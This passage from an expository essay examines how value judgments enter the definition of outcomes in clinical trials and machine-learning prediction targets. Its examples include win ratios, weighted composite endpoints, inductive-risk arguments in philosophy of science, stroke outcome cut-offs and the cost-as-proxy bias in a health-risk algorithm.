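| B | 1, 6, 8 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 |

Treatment A wins five of its nine comparisons with B, B wins five of nine with C, and C wins five of nine with A. Each win ratio is 1.25, so no treatment is best. This can happen because the state scores implied by the win ratio depend on which two groups are being compared. A fixed set of state scores would prevent it, because each treatment would have the same average score in every comparison.

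The win ratio can also change when the average benefit stays the same. If a treatment improves a measurement by 1 point on average and results in each group have a standard deviation of 1 point, the win ratio is 3.17. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the ratio is 1.76. More precise measurements can therefore make the same treatment look better.

A third problem is that the method compares different people, but a patient wants to know how they would do on each treatment. Thomsen and colleagues give an example in which a treatment raises one patient's score from 2 to 3 and another's from 4 to 5, but lowers a third patient's from 6 to 1. The treatment helps two patients and harms one, yet comparing every treated score with every untreated score gives three wins and six losses for the treatment. In a real trial, researchers can't observe the same patient's outcome under both treatments.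 Even if they could, they would still have to decide whether two small benefits outweigh one large harm.

The order in which outcomes are ranked can matter too. Li, Fan and Yang (2026), in *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies*, consider trial teams that agree to put death first but disagree about what comes next, or about how large a difference in quality of life should count as a win. If admissions and quality of life can come in either order and the minimum difference can be 5, 10 or 15 points, there are six acceptable versions of the analysis. Li and colleagues propose choosing the acceptable versions before seeing the results, running them all and reporting the smallest win difference. Investigators would claim a benefit only if every version showed one.

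In one of their simulations, with 300 patients per group, the treatment looked better under some versions and worse under others. An analysis using a single favourable version found a significant benefit 37% of the time, while the worst-case method almost never did. However, every added version makes a real benefit harder to detect. The method also can't correct a fault that all the acceptable versions share. In the example with 18 deaths, every list that puts death first and admissions second gives the same misleading result.

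### Ranking whole outcomes or choosing weights

Investigators can rank each patient's overall outcome instead of separate events. In desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR), they define a short list of overall outcomes, from best to worst, and assign each patient to one. They then compare the groups using $W$, the Mann–Whitney probability that a treated patient did better than a control patient, with ties counting as half. In the example with 100 patients per group, $W$ is 0.293 + 0.593/2, or about 0.59.

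Desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR) can account for combinations of outcomes that the win ratio ignores. For example, investigators could rank a patient who survives with a disabling stroke and repeated admissions below one who survives with the stroke alone. They could also rank some survivors below patients who died, if they thought this reflected what patients want. SOS-AMI, a trial of a drug that patients inject into themselves when they suspect another heart attack, uses a comparable list of six outcomes, from death within seven days to no event, but analyses them with the win ratio.

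A single list makes the ranking easier to discuss, but it doesn't specify how far apart the outcomes are. Because DOOR uses $W$, an admission in the example above still counts as 80% as bad as a death.

A weighted composite fixes these distances in advance. Barnhart (2026), in *Weighted Composite Endpoints Approach*, describes a version in which every patient starts with a score of 1 and each event removes a set fraction of whatever is left. If a heart failure event has a weight of 0.3 and a stroke 0.8, a patient who has both ends with

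$$1 \times (1 - 0.3) \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.14.$$

Death has a weight of 1, which reduces the score to zero. The analysis uses every event instead of only the first or the worst. Averaging the scores produces a curve that looks like an ordinary survival curve.

Barnhart reports an application to four trials with about 58,600 people who had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The trials compared newer blood-thinning drugs with warfarin, an older one. The weights came from a survey of patients:

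| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| Death | 1 |
| Stroke leaving the patient at mRS 4–5 | 0.83 |
| Major bleeding | 0.53 |
| Stroke leaving the patient at mRS 2–3 | 0.28 |
| Blood clot elsewhere in the body | 0.13 |
| Less serious bleeding that needs attention | 0.10 |
| Stroke leaving the patient at mRS 0–1 | 0.04 |

After two years, the total harm was equivalent to 11.74 deaths per 100 patients with the newer drugs and 12.85 with warfarin. The difference of 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.61) is easier to understand than a win ratio because it states the benefit in terms of deaths avoided. But it still depends on the survey, in which patients considered a severe stroke somewhat less bad than death. The Dutch heart patients considered a disabling stroke worse than death.

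Pocock and colleagues say that researchers rarely use weighted composites because they find it hard to agree on the weights. Barnhart replies that the other methods also impose implicit weights, since time to first event gives every event a weight of 1 and the win ratio gives every win the same weight. To handle disagreement, she proposes letting readers enter their own weights on a website and building collections of agreed weights for particular diseases. This would suit a patient choosing a treatment, but a regulator would still have to settle on one set.

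The formula for combining events also matters, even when everyone agrees on the weights. Because each event removes a fraction of the remaining score, a patient who has had a stroke with a weight of 0.8 has a score of 0.2, and their later death lowers the score by only 0.2. Preventing the death of someone without a stroke would count five times as much, which is the kind of discounting that disability-rights advocates object to in quality-adjusted life years. Investigators could add the weights instead of multiplying, so that a death would always count as 1. But a heart failure event and a stroke would then add up to 1.1, and surviving both would count as worse than dying without either.

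## Whether the value judgment can be avoided

Researchers often treat the definition of a target as a technical matter, and philosophers have proposed several ways to keep value judgments out of it. Most of these proposals come from defenders of value-free science, who hold that only epistemic values, such as accuracy and explanatory power, should affect what scientists conclude, not moral or political ones. This view dominated the philosophy of science for much of the twentieth century, although *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) suggests it has become less common among philosophers since 2000.

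Two arguments against value-free science are easy to confuse. One is that scientists need values to decide how much evidence is enough. The other is that values enter through the definitions of what scientists study, which would be true even if there were no uncertainty.

### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) pointed out that scientists accept and reject hypotheses even though evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison needs to be much surer than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

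A short calculation shows how the cost of a mistake sets the standard. Let $p$ be the probability that the drug is safe, $a$ the cost of accepting it as safe when it isn't, and $r$ the cost of rejecting it when it is. Accepting it has the lower expected cost if

$$(1-p)\,a < p\,r, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{a}{a+r}.$$

If wrongly accepting the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the probability that it is safe has to be above 99.9% to justify accepting it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be with belt buckles, a probability above 50% is enough.

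The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists run this risk throughout their work, not only when they draw a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical toxicologists, who gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours. Pathologists examined the same rat liver slides in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so much that they settled the classifications by majority vote.

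A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer and may lead to weak regulation. Calling them all cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may burden industry needlessly. Hiding the rats' doses from the pathologists would normally help, but the two higher doses caused other liver damage visible on the slides. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which mistake would be worse. A stroke rater who can't decide between levels 3 and 4 of the modified Rankin Scale (mRS) has a similar problem if the cut-off lies between them.

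Nagel (1961) replies in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* that this argument does not cover all of science. A physicist choosing between two hypotheses about energy exchanges in atoms may have nothing at stake except getting the answer right. The exception is fair, but it rarely applies in medicine, where people usually act on the answer.

### What remains when nothing is uncertain

Better evidence reduces inductive risk. A larger rat study would produce fewer errors of both kinds, although Douglas notes that even a study with 200 rats cost about $3 million. But people could still disagree about the result of a stroke trial even if it were so large that chance played no part and every rating were correct.

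In TREVO 2, more patients became independent with the newer clot-removal device, but more also died. Even if the trial's percentages were exact, choosing between the devices would require judging how good life with disability is.

A useful test is therefore whether a dispute would survive perfect knowledge of every patient's outcome. In EXCEL, the trial of stents against bypass surgery, doctors disagreed about whether the extra deaths with stents were due to chance. Perfect knowledge would settle that, but not whether a heart attack should count as much as a death. In DESTINY II, the trial of skull-opening surgery in older patients, it would show whether surgery helps more people reach level 3, but not whether level 4 is a good outcome. Inductive risk matters in all these trials, because investigators must choose a significance level and decide when to stop, but the main disagreements about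 their targets are about definitions.

Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, has a name for scientific claims that depend on such definitions. She calls a hypothesis a mixed claim if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a statistical relation.
2. At least one of its variables has a definition that presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (A prudential judgment is about what is good for a person.)

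One of her examples is the claim that people with long commutes tend to have lower well-being. Researchers can test this, but first they have to decide whether well-being means pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or functioning well, and that decision is partly about what makes a life go well.

"The treatment improves outcome" is also a mixed claim. DESTINY II could establish by random assignment and counting that surgery led to more outcomes at levels 0 to 4. But calling those outcomes good assumes that life at level 4 is better than death, and by enough to count as success. The claim that surgery left more patients alive after six months requires no such judgment, so people can accept it whether they would dread or welcome life at level 5.

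Investigators may make this value judgment without noticing. Alexandrova counts a claim as mixed even if the scientist only followed the field's standard procedure. A trial team that copies a cut-off from an earlier trial also copies that trial's ranking of outcomes, whatever the team's members think of life at level 3.

The definition also limits what researchers can find. Alexandrova observes that if they measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are, they cannot identify someone who complains constantly but is doing well. Similarly, if they count only levels 0 to 2 as good in a trial, they cannot detect a benefit for patients who move from level 5 to level 3. Recruiting more patients would not solve this problem, although it would help with inductive risk.

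### Leaving the valuation to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children needs to be very sure that the batch is safe, while a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys can accept more risk. Because no single verdict suits both, the scientist should tell them how probable it is that the batch is safe and let each decide what to do.

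This division of labour also works for trials. Investigators would publish the share of patients who end at each level, and patients, doctors or regulators would score each level. Because the DESTINY II investigators published results for every level, anyone who rejects their cut-off can recalculate the benefit with different scores. Later defenders of value-free risk assessment similarly recommend that analysts aim only for accurate estimates and that decision-makers bring in values openly afterwards.

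Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that this is one of the weightiest objections to his view. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

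Other objections are practical. Douglas points out that decision-makers never see many of the risks scientists take during a study, such as when they classify a borderline slide, and so cannot allow for them. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policy makers cannot avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

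These objections are all about inductive risk. Jeffrey's proposal has a different weakness when the problem is a definition, because publishing the whole distribution removes the cut-off but not the scale. The mRS can put the loss of language and the loss of the use of an arm at the same level, so someone who considers the first much worse cannot use the published figures to reflect this, whatever scores they give the levels. Investigators could record language separately, but they cannot record everything, and what they choose to record depends partly on what they think matters.

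Someone also has to choose the scores eventually, because a surgeon must decide whether to operate and a regulator must decide whether to approve a treatment. Jeffrey's proposal changes who makes the value judgment and how many other people it binds. A patient who picks scores for her own treatment imposes them on nobody else, whereas a cut-off built into a trial's main result affects every later patient. This advantage is a good reason to publish full results, but decisions based on those results still require value judgments.

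### Applying a standard without endorsing it

Another way to keep values out of science is to separate two meanings of "value judgment". Nagel's example is anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells. A physiologist who finds an animal anaemic by comparing it with a standard makes what Nagel calls a characterizing judgment. If the physiologist adds that anaemia is a bad condition, that is an appraising judgment. The physiologist can make the first judgment without the second, and Nagel sees no reason why social scientists could not do the same.

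A rater who puts a stroke patient at level 4 makes a characterizing judgment. The patient cannot walk unassisted, and anyone can see this without approving or disapproving of it. Investigators can also make a mixed claim conditional, for example by saying that if a good outcome means levels 0 to 4, surgery raised the share of good outcomes in DESTINY II. Even someone who considers level 4 worse than death can accept that claim.

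Alexandrova objects that scientists would still have to decide which definition to put after the "if". They could use the definition of the community they study, but its members disagree. They could try every definition, but there are too many. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or elected decision-makers, but such choices come up throughout a study, and scientists often know things that bear on them. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being partly because they knew what happened to orphans raised in institutions.

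In *Values in science*, Peters (2020) answers each of these points. Scientists could use the definition that most people in a community accept, or report how many people accept each definition. They could also choose a definition because nobody has studied it yet, which is an epistemic reason. Philosophers or officials who did their job well would listen to what scientists know. Peters also questions whether defining a concept is part of science at all. If the defining comes before the science, the research that follows can be value-free even when the definition is not. On this view, choosing a definition of well-being is like choosing a research topic, and almost everyone accepts that values play a role in that choice.

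Peters is right that the conditional claim is neutral, and it makes the definition hard to overlook. The comparison with choosing a topic also suggests a simple improvement. A team that counts levels 0 to 2 could report that more patients were "independent", which describes what it studied, rather than that more had a "good outcome", which invites readers to agree that nothing else matters.

But it makes no difference to the patient whether the definition belongs to science or comes before it. If a hospital offers an operation only when the predicted chance of levels 0 to 2 is high enough, someone, whether a scientist, a philosopher or a committee, has decided that survival at level 3 does not count in favour of operating. The hospital cannot act on a conditional claim until someone asserts the condition.

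The comparison with anaemia is also weak because stroke researchers agree less on what a good outcome is than physiologists do on what anaemia is. In Nagel's account, a characterizing judgment compares a case with a commonly recognised and fairly clear type. Physiologists broadly agree on what anaemia is, although the normal number of red cells varies with age and altitude, whereas stroke trials use different cut-offs for a good outcome. Assigning an mRS level is a characterizing judgment, but calling that level a "good outcome" usually adds an appraisal.

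In practice, the condition also tends to be left out. Papers define "favourable" in the methods section, but the abstract, the press release and the next review use the word without its definition. Peters acknowledges that scientists often leave out such definitions when they report their conclusions. Nagel supported asking researchers to state their values openly, but thought that this "verges on being a counsel of perfection" because people are unaware of many of their own assumptions. He put more trust in criticism from researchers with different values.

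### Detecting an effect and valuing it

Trial statisticians can offer a narrower defence, which is that an endpoint is a tool for finding out whether a treatment does anything, and that they choose a cut-off because an effect will show up clearly there. On this account, when they put level 3 and death in the same class, they are ignoring the difference between the two, not judging them to be equally bad.

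Statistical practice gives this defence some support. The statistically best cut-off moves toward death when a trial recruits sicker patients, which would make no sense if the cut-off expressed how good life is at each level. The logic of significance tests also supports the defence, because if a treatment has no effect at all, patients in both groups should do about equally well on any endpoint. A clear difference on any of them is therefore evidence that the treatment does something. A small early trial might reasonably use a brain scan or a blood test for this purpose without ranking lives.

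However, a trial can detect an effect without showing a benefit. A significant result at 0–2 in TREVO 2 would be evidence that the two devices differ, but not that patients are better off with the newer one, since more of the patients treated with it died.

How people use the result matters even more. Suppose a regulator approves stroke drugs only if they significantly increase the share of patients at levels 0 to 2. A drug that reliably moves people from level 5 to level 3 will fail, so patients it could have helped to walk again will not get it. The rule gives no value to that recovery, even if the statistician suggested the cut-off only because it was sensitive and the regulator never considered the value of being able to walk again.

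Using a convention ranks lives when it determines which treatments are approved, which patients receive them or what a model learns to predict. The same cut-off can therefore be harmless in one setting but not in another. A regulator can avoid the problem by treating the endpoint as evidence of an effect, then considering deaths, severe disability and all other outcomes before deciding. This is harder when a model is optimised directly on the label, because training has no later step in which someone considers the other outcomes.

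### Targets in machine learning

Philosophers have made similar arguments about software that predicts recidivism, or whether someone who has committed a crime will commit another. In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) draws on work on inductive risk and on the wider idea of epistemic risk, the risk of error at any stage of producing knowledge. He argues that machine-learning systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because their designers have to make trade-offs that reflect values. He also examines *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court case about using proprietary recidivism software in criminal sentencing. Keeping such software secret makes it harder for defendants to find out which trade-offs its designers made.

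A recidivism target can raise both factual and evaluative problems. Nobody can observe every crime, so designers might use arrests as a proxy. Two neighbourhoods might each have 1,000 people recently released from prison, of whom 400 commit another crime within two years. If police arrest half of those offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, the label "reoffended" will apply to 200 people in the first and 100 in the second, even though the same number reoffended in both.

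Fairness checks may not reveal this. One common criterion, separation, requires that predictions not depend on group among people with the same label. Another, sufficiency, requires that labels not depend on group among people with the same prediction. A model that predicted every arrest perfectly would satisfy both, yet it would still mark twice as many people as future offenders in the first neighbourhood as in the second. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns that such criteria can be meaningless or misleading when the target itself is the source of the discrimination. More data would not help either, because it would only make the model better at predicting the flawed target.

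Perfect records would solve the problem of unequal arrests, but the designers would still have to decide what counts as reoffending. If shoplifting and armed robbery both count, the target treats them as equally important to prevent, much as a composite endpoint can count a night in hospital the same as a death. The designers would also have to choose how long to follow people. Someone who steals once, after three years, counts as a reoffender under a five-year target but not under a two-year one.

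*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) similarly argues that, in hiring, an employer may choose a target that seems to serve its business but disadvantages some groups, when another target would have served the business just as well and disadvantaged them less. The employer then cannot defend its choice as a business necessity. *Making Intelligence* (2022) extends this kind of argument to IQ tests and machine-learning benchmarks. It combines inductive risk with work on "thick" concepts, such as "cruel" and "well-being", which both describe and evaluate.

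### Whether contested targets are arbitrary

Even if every target depends on values that people dispute, some may be better than others, because people can criticise a definition without first agreeing on how good each state of health is.

Some definitions rest on factual mistakes. For example, the 2026 review counted level 4 as favourable on the grounds that people at that level can walk unassisted, which they cannot. Other definitions have effects that are hard to justify. A success rate calculated only among survivors can rise because more of the disabled patients died, and the weights implied by a rank test change with the mix of patients in the trial.

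Facts can also bear on values without settling them. Alexandrova cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who grants that value judgments don't follow logically from facts but points out that scientific theories don't follow logically from observations either. Facts can still count for or against a value judgment, just as observations can count for or against a theory. If someone gives level 4 a very low score because they expect people there to be miserable, evidence that many adapt is a reason to raise it. The same evidence may not change the score if their reason is that they never want to depend on others for washing and dressing.

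Disagreements about values often don't affect the result. People with different values can agree, for example, that clot removal helps after very large strokes, because it reduced both deaths and severe disability. Alexandrova recommends checking for this kind of agreement before trying to resolve the dispute. Where there is none, she wants researchers to state their assumptions and discuss the choice with others, including the people it will affect. *Can the science of well-being be value free?* adds that the field's legitimacy depends on making such choices openly and inclusively, not on finding the one true definition of well-being.

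This may give too much weight to procedure. A careful, open and inclusive public survey can still produce poor weights if most participants wrongly predict how they would feel at level 4. Critics can then object to the result even though the procedure was fair. But an unfair procedure is also a problem, even when its result is reasonable, because the people affected had no chance to object.

Better facts and fairer procedures will still leave some disagreements. Two patients could know everything about the results of TREVO 2 and life with a disability, and still prefer different devices because they value that life differently. A doctor with both devices can give each patient the one they prefer, but a hospital that stocks only one has to choose whose values to follow.

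## Training a clinical model on the chosen outcome

A hospital that trains a prediction model also has to decide which outcomes count as good for its future patients. Readers of a trial can check the number of deaths or the share of patients at each outcome level as well as the main result. But a model trained on "good outcome" gives a doctor only the probability of that label, so its prediction doesn't distinguish between outcomes that share a label.

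Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels of past patients as closely as possible. Developers then test it on other patients labelled in the same way. If the label puts level 3 of the modified Rankin Scale (mRS) in the same class as death, a model can give a 95% risk of "poor outcome" both to someone who will walk again and to someone who will die, and the test will count neither prediction as a mistake. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* points out that when the training and test data contain the same labelling errors, the performance figures cannot reveal them. Nor can the figures reveal that a label is badly defined, even if developers apply it without error.

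### Where stroke models cut the scale

Models that predict recovery from stroke still use different cut-offs. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative multimodal CT for selection of acute anterior circulation occlusion stroke patients*, count levels 0 to 3 as favourable, although they acknowledge that most studies use 0 to 2. Their 131 patients, treated at a Chinese hospital, had blocked brain arteries that doctors reopened through a catheter. Their preferred model combines clinical measurements, such as age and blood sugar, with scores from brain scans. It classified 77% of patients correctly, and its area under the ROC curve averaged 0.83 in cross-validation. The researchers say the sample is small and others need to test the model before doctors use it.

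They justify the cut-off by citing earlier studies in which patients at levels 2 and 3 had similar survival over seven years and similar quality of life, and by arguing that patients and families may consider moderate disability acceptable. Other evidence is mixed. In the Oxfordshire cohort, the probability of death, dementia or a move to a care home within five years rose steeply between levels 2 and 3 but hardly at all between levels 3 and 4, which favours a cut after level 2. The Japanese utility weights fall by 0.12 between levels 2 and 3 and by 0.21 between levels 3 and 4, which favours a cut after level 3. The better cut therefore depends partly on whether staying out of a care home matters more than how people value their health.

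Of the 54 patients with an unfavourable outcome, 14 had died and 40 were alive at level 4 or 5. Luo and colleagues note that different factors may predict death and severe disability, and they recommend separating the two in future research. This matters because they intend the model to help doctors and families decide whether to operate. In one of their examples, an 86-year-old man had a predicted risk of an unfavourable outcome of about 95% and was at level 5 after 90 days. A doctor might take such a high risk as a reason not to operate, but the model cannot estimate what would have happened without the operation, because the study included only patients whose arteries doctors had reopened. If the man would otherwise have died, whether the operation helped him depends on how level 5 compares with death, and the label puts both in the same category.

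A model can instead predict every level. Zhang, Mlynash and colleagues (2021), in *Ordinal Prediction Model of 90-Day Modified Rankin Scale in Ischemic Stroke*, fitted one to 297 patients and tested it on 160 from another study. It uses only a patient's age and the score on the NIHSS, a scale of stroke severity, at discharge or on day 5, whichever came first. The predicted probability of ending at level $k$ or better is

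$$P(\text{level} \le k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c_k - 0.05 \times \text{age} - 0.31 \times \text{NIHSS})}},$$

where $c_k$ is 5.62 for level 2, 7.06 for level 3 and 8.55 for level 4. For an 80-year-old with an NIHSS score of 8, this gives the following results:

| Good outcome | Predicted probability |
|---|---|
| Levels 0–2 | 30% |
| Levels 0–3 | 64% |
| Levels 0–4 | 89% |

The same patient will probably have a poor outcome with a cut at 0–2 and a good one with a cut at 0–3. With predictions for every level, a doctor can see that much of the probability, 34%, is at level 3, and a family can decide for itself how good or bad that would be. (The figures are only illustrative. The published coefficients are rounded, and Zhang and colleagues left out patients who died in hospital and duplicated some at level 5, which was rare in their data.)

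In the test group, the model predicted the exact level for 34% of patients and came within one level for 78%. The 34% is not comparable to the 77% accuracy of Luo and colleagues' two-class model, because with two classes a prediction of survival at level 4 counts as correct even if the patient dies. Human raters also disagree about the exact level, so no model could match their ratings perfectly. Zhang and colleagues cite a concern, raised in a review of prediction tools for stroke rehabilitation, that a forecast of "good" or "poor" is not detailed enough to be useful.

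### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Stroke researchers can rate disability directly. In many other projects, nobody has recorded the outcome that matters, so developers train the model on a proxy. American health systems, for example, use commercial software to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

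*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used software product at a large academic hospital. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The software used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year to produce a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' actual health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and other records.

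Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The problem came from the target, because the software predicted the cost of care, and unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Comparing average costs would have hidden this, because Black patients in the sample cost more, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for White patients. But they also had more chronic conditions, with an average of 1.9 compared with 1.2. That is roughly $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients, although this comparison is crude because conditions differ in severity.

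Even a perfect forecast of cost would rank a sick person who gets little care below a healthier person who gets more, although cost had looked like a good proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs with the number of chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while HealthExec reports 84%.

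The new target still involves value judgments. A plain count of chronic conditions gives high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. That may often be true, but a patient with six conditions that nurses can do little about may benefit less than one with two badly controlled conditions.

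### When several targets are defensible

*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the choice of target matters in a public, partly synthetic version of the same data. The researchers trained separate models to predict total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions. They compared the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. The share of Black patients differed by more than ten percentage points between models, while most measures, such as the share of all costs these patients accounted for, differed by less than five.

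A hospital doesn't have to choose only one of these targets. It can put the three predictions on a common scale and rank patients by a weighted average:

$$\hat{y} = \alpha_1 \hat{y}_{\text{cost}} + \alpha_2 \hat{y}_{\text{avoidable}} + \alpha_3 \hat{y}_{\text{conditions}},$$

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that changing the weights could change the decision for nearly 5% of patients. By comparison, switching between models that predicted the same target almost equally well could change it for only about 1% to 2%. Developers who spend months improving a model's accuracy may therefore have less influence on who gets help than whoever chose the target.

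The weights that selected the most Black patients were 0.05 for total cost, 0 for avoidable cost and 0.95 for chronic conditions. The researchers found these weights by searching for that result, without assessing how much each outcome matters. This method is reasonable if the hospital aims to reduce racial disparities, but the weights then reflect a judgment about who should receive help, and people might mistake them for a finding about medical need.

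When the researchers selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of the patients selected were the same whatever weights they used. A hospital can enrol these patients without settling the disagreement over weights, which affects only the remaining places.

Public agencies already combine targets in this way. Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe a tool for prioritising housing services for homeless people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It adds the predicted probabilities of three events in the next year: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. This gives the three events equal weight, so a ten-point higher risk of jail raises someone's priority as much as a ten-point higher risk of psychiatric admission.

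### How developers settle on a target

Studies of developers at work suggest that they often choose targets for practical reasons. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* draws on six months that one author spent working in a company's data science team. It describes a project at a subsidiary that sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a loan but had poor credit. Managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team first defined a good lead as one that a dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions. So the team changed the target to credit scores, which it had for about 10% of leads, and finally to whether a score was above 500.

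The team chose 500 because market analysis and business lore suggested that people with scores above it were much more likely to get a loan. The cut-off also made the data easier to use, because different suppliers had reported scores in overlapping ranges and a single cut-off made most of the overlaps irrelevant. However, many people scored between 476 and 525, and the models were barely better than chance at predicting which side of 500 they were on. The company halted the project two months later. A business analyst blamed the difficulty of separating bad credit scores from slightly less bad ones, which was a problem only because of the last definition the team had chosen.

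Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in healthcare and education. When choosing a prediction target, the interviewees considered its validity (whether it measures what it should), how well they could predict it, how simple it was, what resources it needed and whether it would work in other places. They were often willing to compromise on validity, but several had firm minimums for predictive performance. One used an area under the ROC curve of 0.7 to decide whether to continue with a project. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that interviewees treated the two differently because a single number can express performance, whereas validity requires several kinds of evidence.

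One interviewee set out to predict health complications of diabetes and began with a cardiovascular outcome. This was hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to the blood tests that the model used as inputs. The switch made prediction easier but might have made it nearly circular. It also meant that the model predicted a different kind of harm to patients. The interviewee accepted these limits because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but said that the limits would matter more in a model for clinical use.

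A measure of accuracy can also be a poor definition of success. Another interviewee built software to grade essays from 1 to 6 and optimised it for the most common measure in the field. The model graded middling essays accurately but almost never gave a 6, and some students made 30 to 60 attempts to get one. The team eventually changed the measure, accepting some loss of accuracy so that students could earn the top grade.

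Ease of prediction also gives developers a reason to turn a numerical outcome into two classes. *Target Variable Engineering* (Clark, 2023) compared models that predicted 30 numerical targets, such as the price of an Airbnb listing, with models that predicted only whether each value was above average. The numerical models needed about 87 rounds of tuning on average to come within 5% of their best performance, while the two-class models needed about 6. Using two classes therefore saves computing time, but that saving is unrelated to whether the difference between two values on the same side of the cut-off matters to anyone.

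These studies show how a team can move away from its original goal through a series of steps that are each sensible. They can't show how common such choices are, since one follows a single company and another draws its interviewees from the researchers' professional networks.

### When to act on a prediction

Someone has to decide how high a model's predicted probability must be before they act on it. This decision threshold is separate from the label's cut-off, which defines the outcome being predicted. For example, a hospital might define a poor outcome as levels 4 to 6 and offer extra rehabilitation to anyone whose predicted risk of it is above 20%. It could change either the definition or the threshold without changing the other.

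The decision threshold follows from the same rule as in the discussion of Rudner's argument, written as odds. For a treatment that helps only people with a certain disease, let $p$ be the probability that the patient has it, $B$ the benefit of treating someone who has it, and $H$ the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treating is better on average if $pB > (1-p)H$, so the threshold $t$, where the two sides are equal, satisfies

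$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{H}{B}.$$

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) applies this rule to prostate biopsies. A doctor who recommends a biopsy whenever the risk of aggressive cancer is above 10% is using odds of 1 to 9, and so considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing a needless biopsy.

In their hypothetical example, 10% of men with a raised blood marker have aggressive cancer, and a further test detects 40% of the cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, 100 have cancer. The test leads to 40 useful biopsies and 90 needless ones, while a biopsy for everyone leads to 100 useful and 900 needless ones. To compare the two policies, one can subtract the needless biopsies, each multiplied by $t/(1-t)$, from the cancers found:

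| Threshold | A missed cancer is as bad as | Biopsy everyone | Use the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 needless biopsies | 53 | 35 |
| 10% | 9 needless biopsies | 0 | 30 |
| 20% | 4 needless biopsies | −125 | 18 |

The test is equally accurate in every row, but whether doctors should use it depends on the threshold. Performing a biopsy on everyone finds 60 more cancers but leads to 810 more needless biopsies, so it is the better policy for anyone who considers a missed cancer more than 13.5 times as bad as a needless biopsy. Vickers and colleagues point out that patients can reasonably differ on this. A younger man with children at home may care most about finding a cancer early, while someone else may strongly dislike invasive procedures.

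The risk threshold for treatment also depends on how effective the treatment is. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people. Treatment is worthwhile only for people whose risk is above 10%, because at 10% the drug lowers the risk by one percentage point, which only offsets the side effect. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%.

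Developers sometimes use a default threshold instead of considering the harms. A common default is 50%, which treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens* uses it as a "neutral and interpretable reference point" for a model that detects antibiotic-resistant bacteria in wounds. The paper acknowledges that this gives a missed resistant infection the same weight as unnecessary treatment for resistance, and it does not recommend 50% for clinical use.

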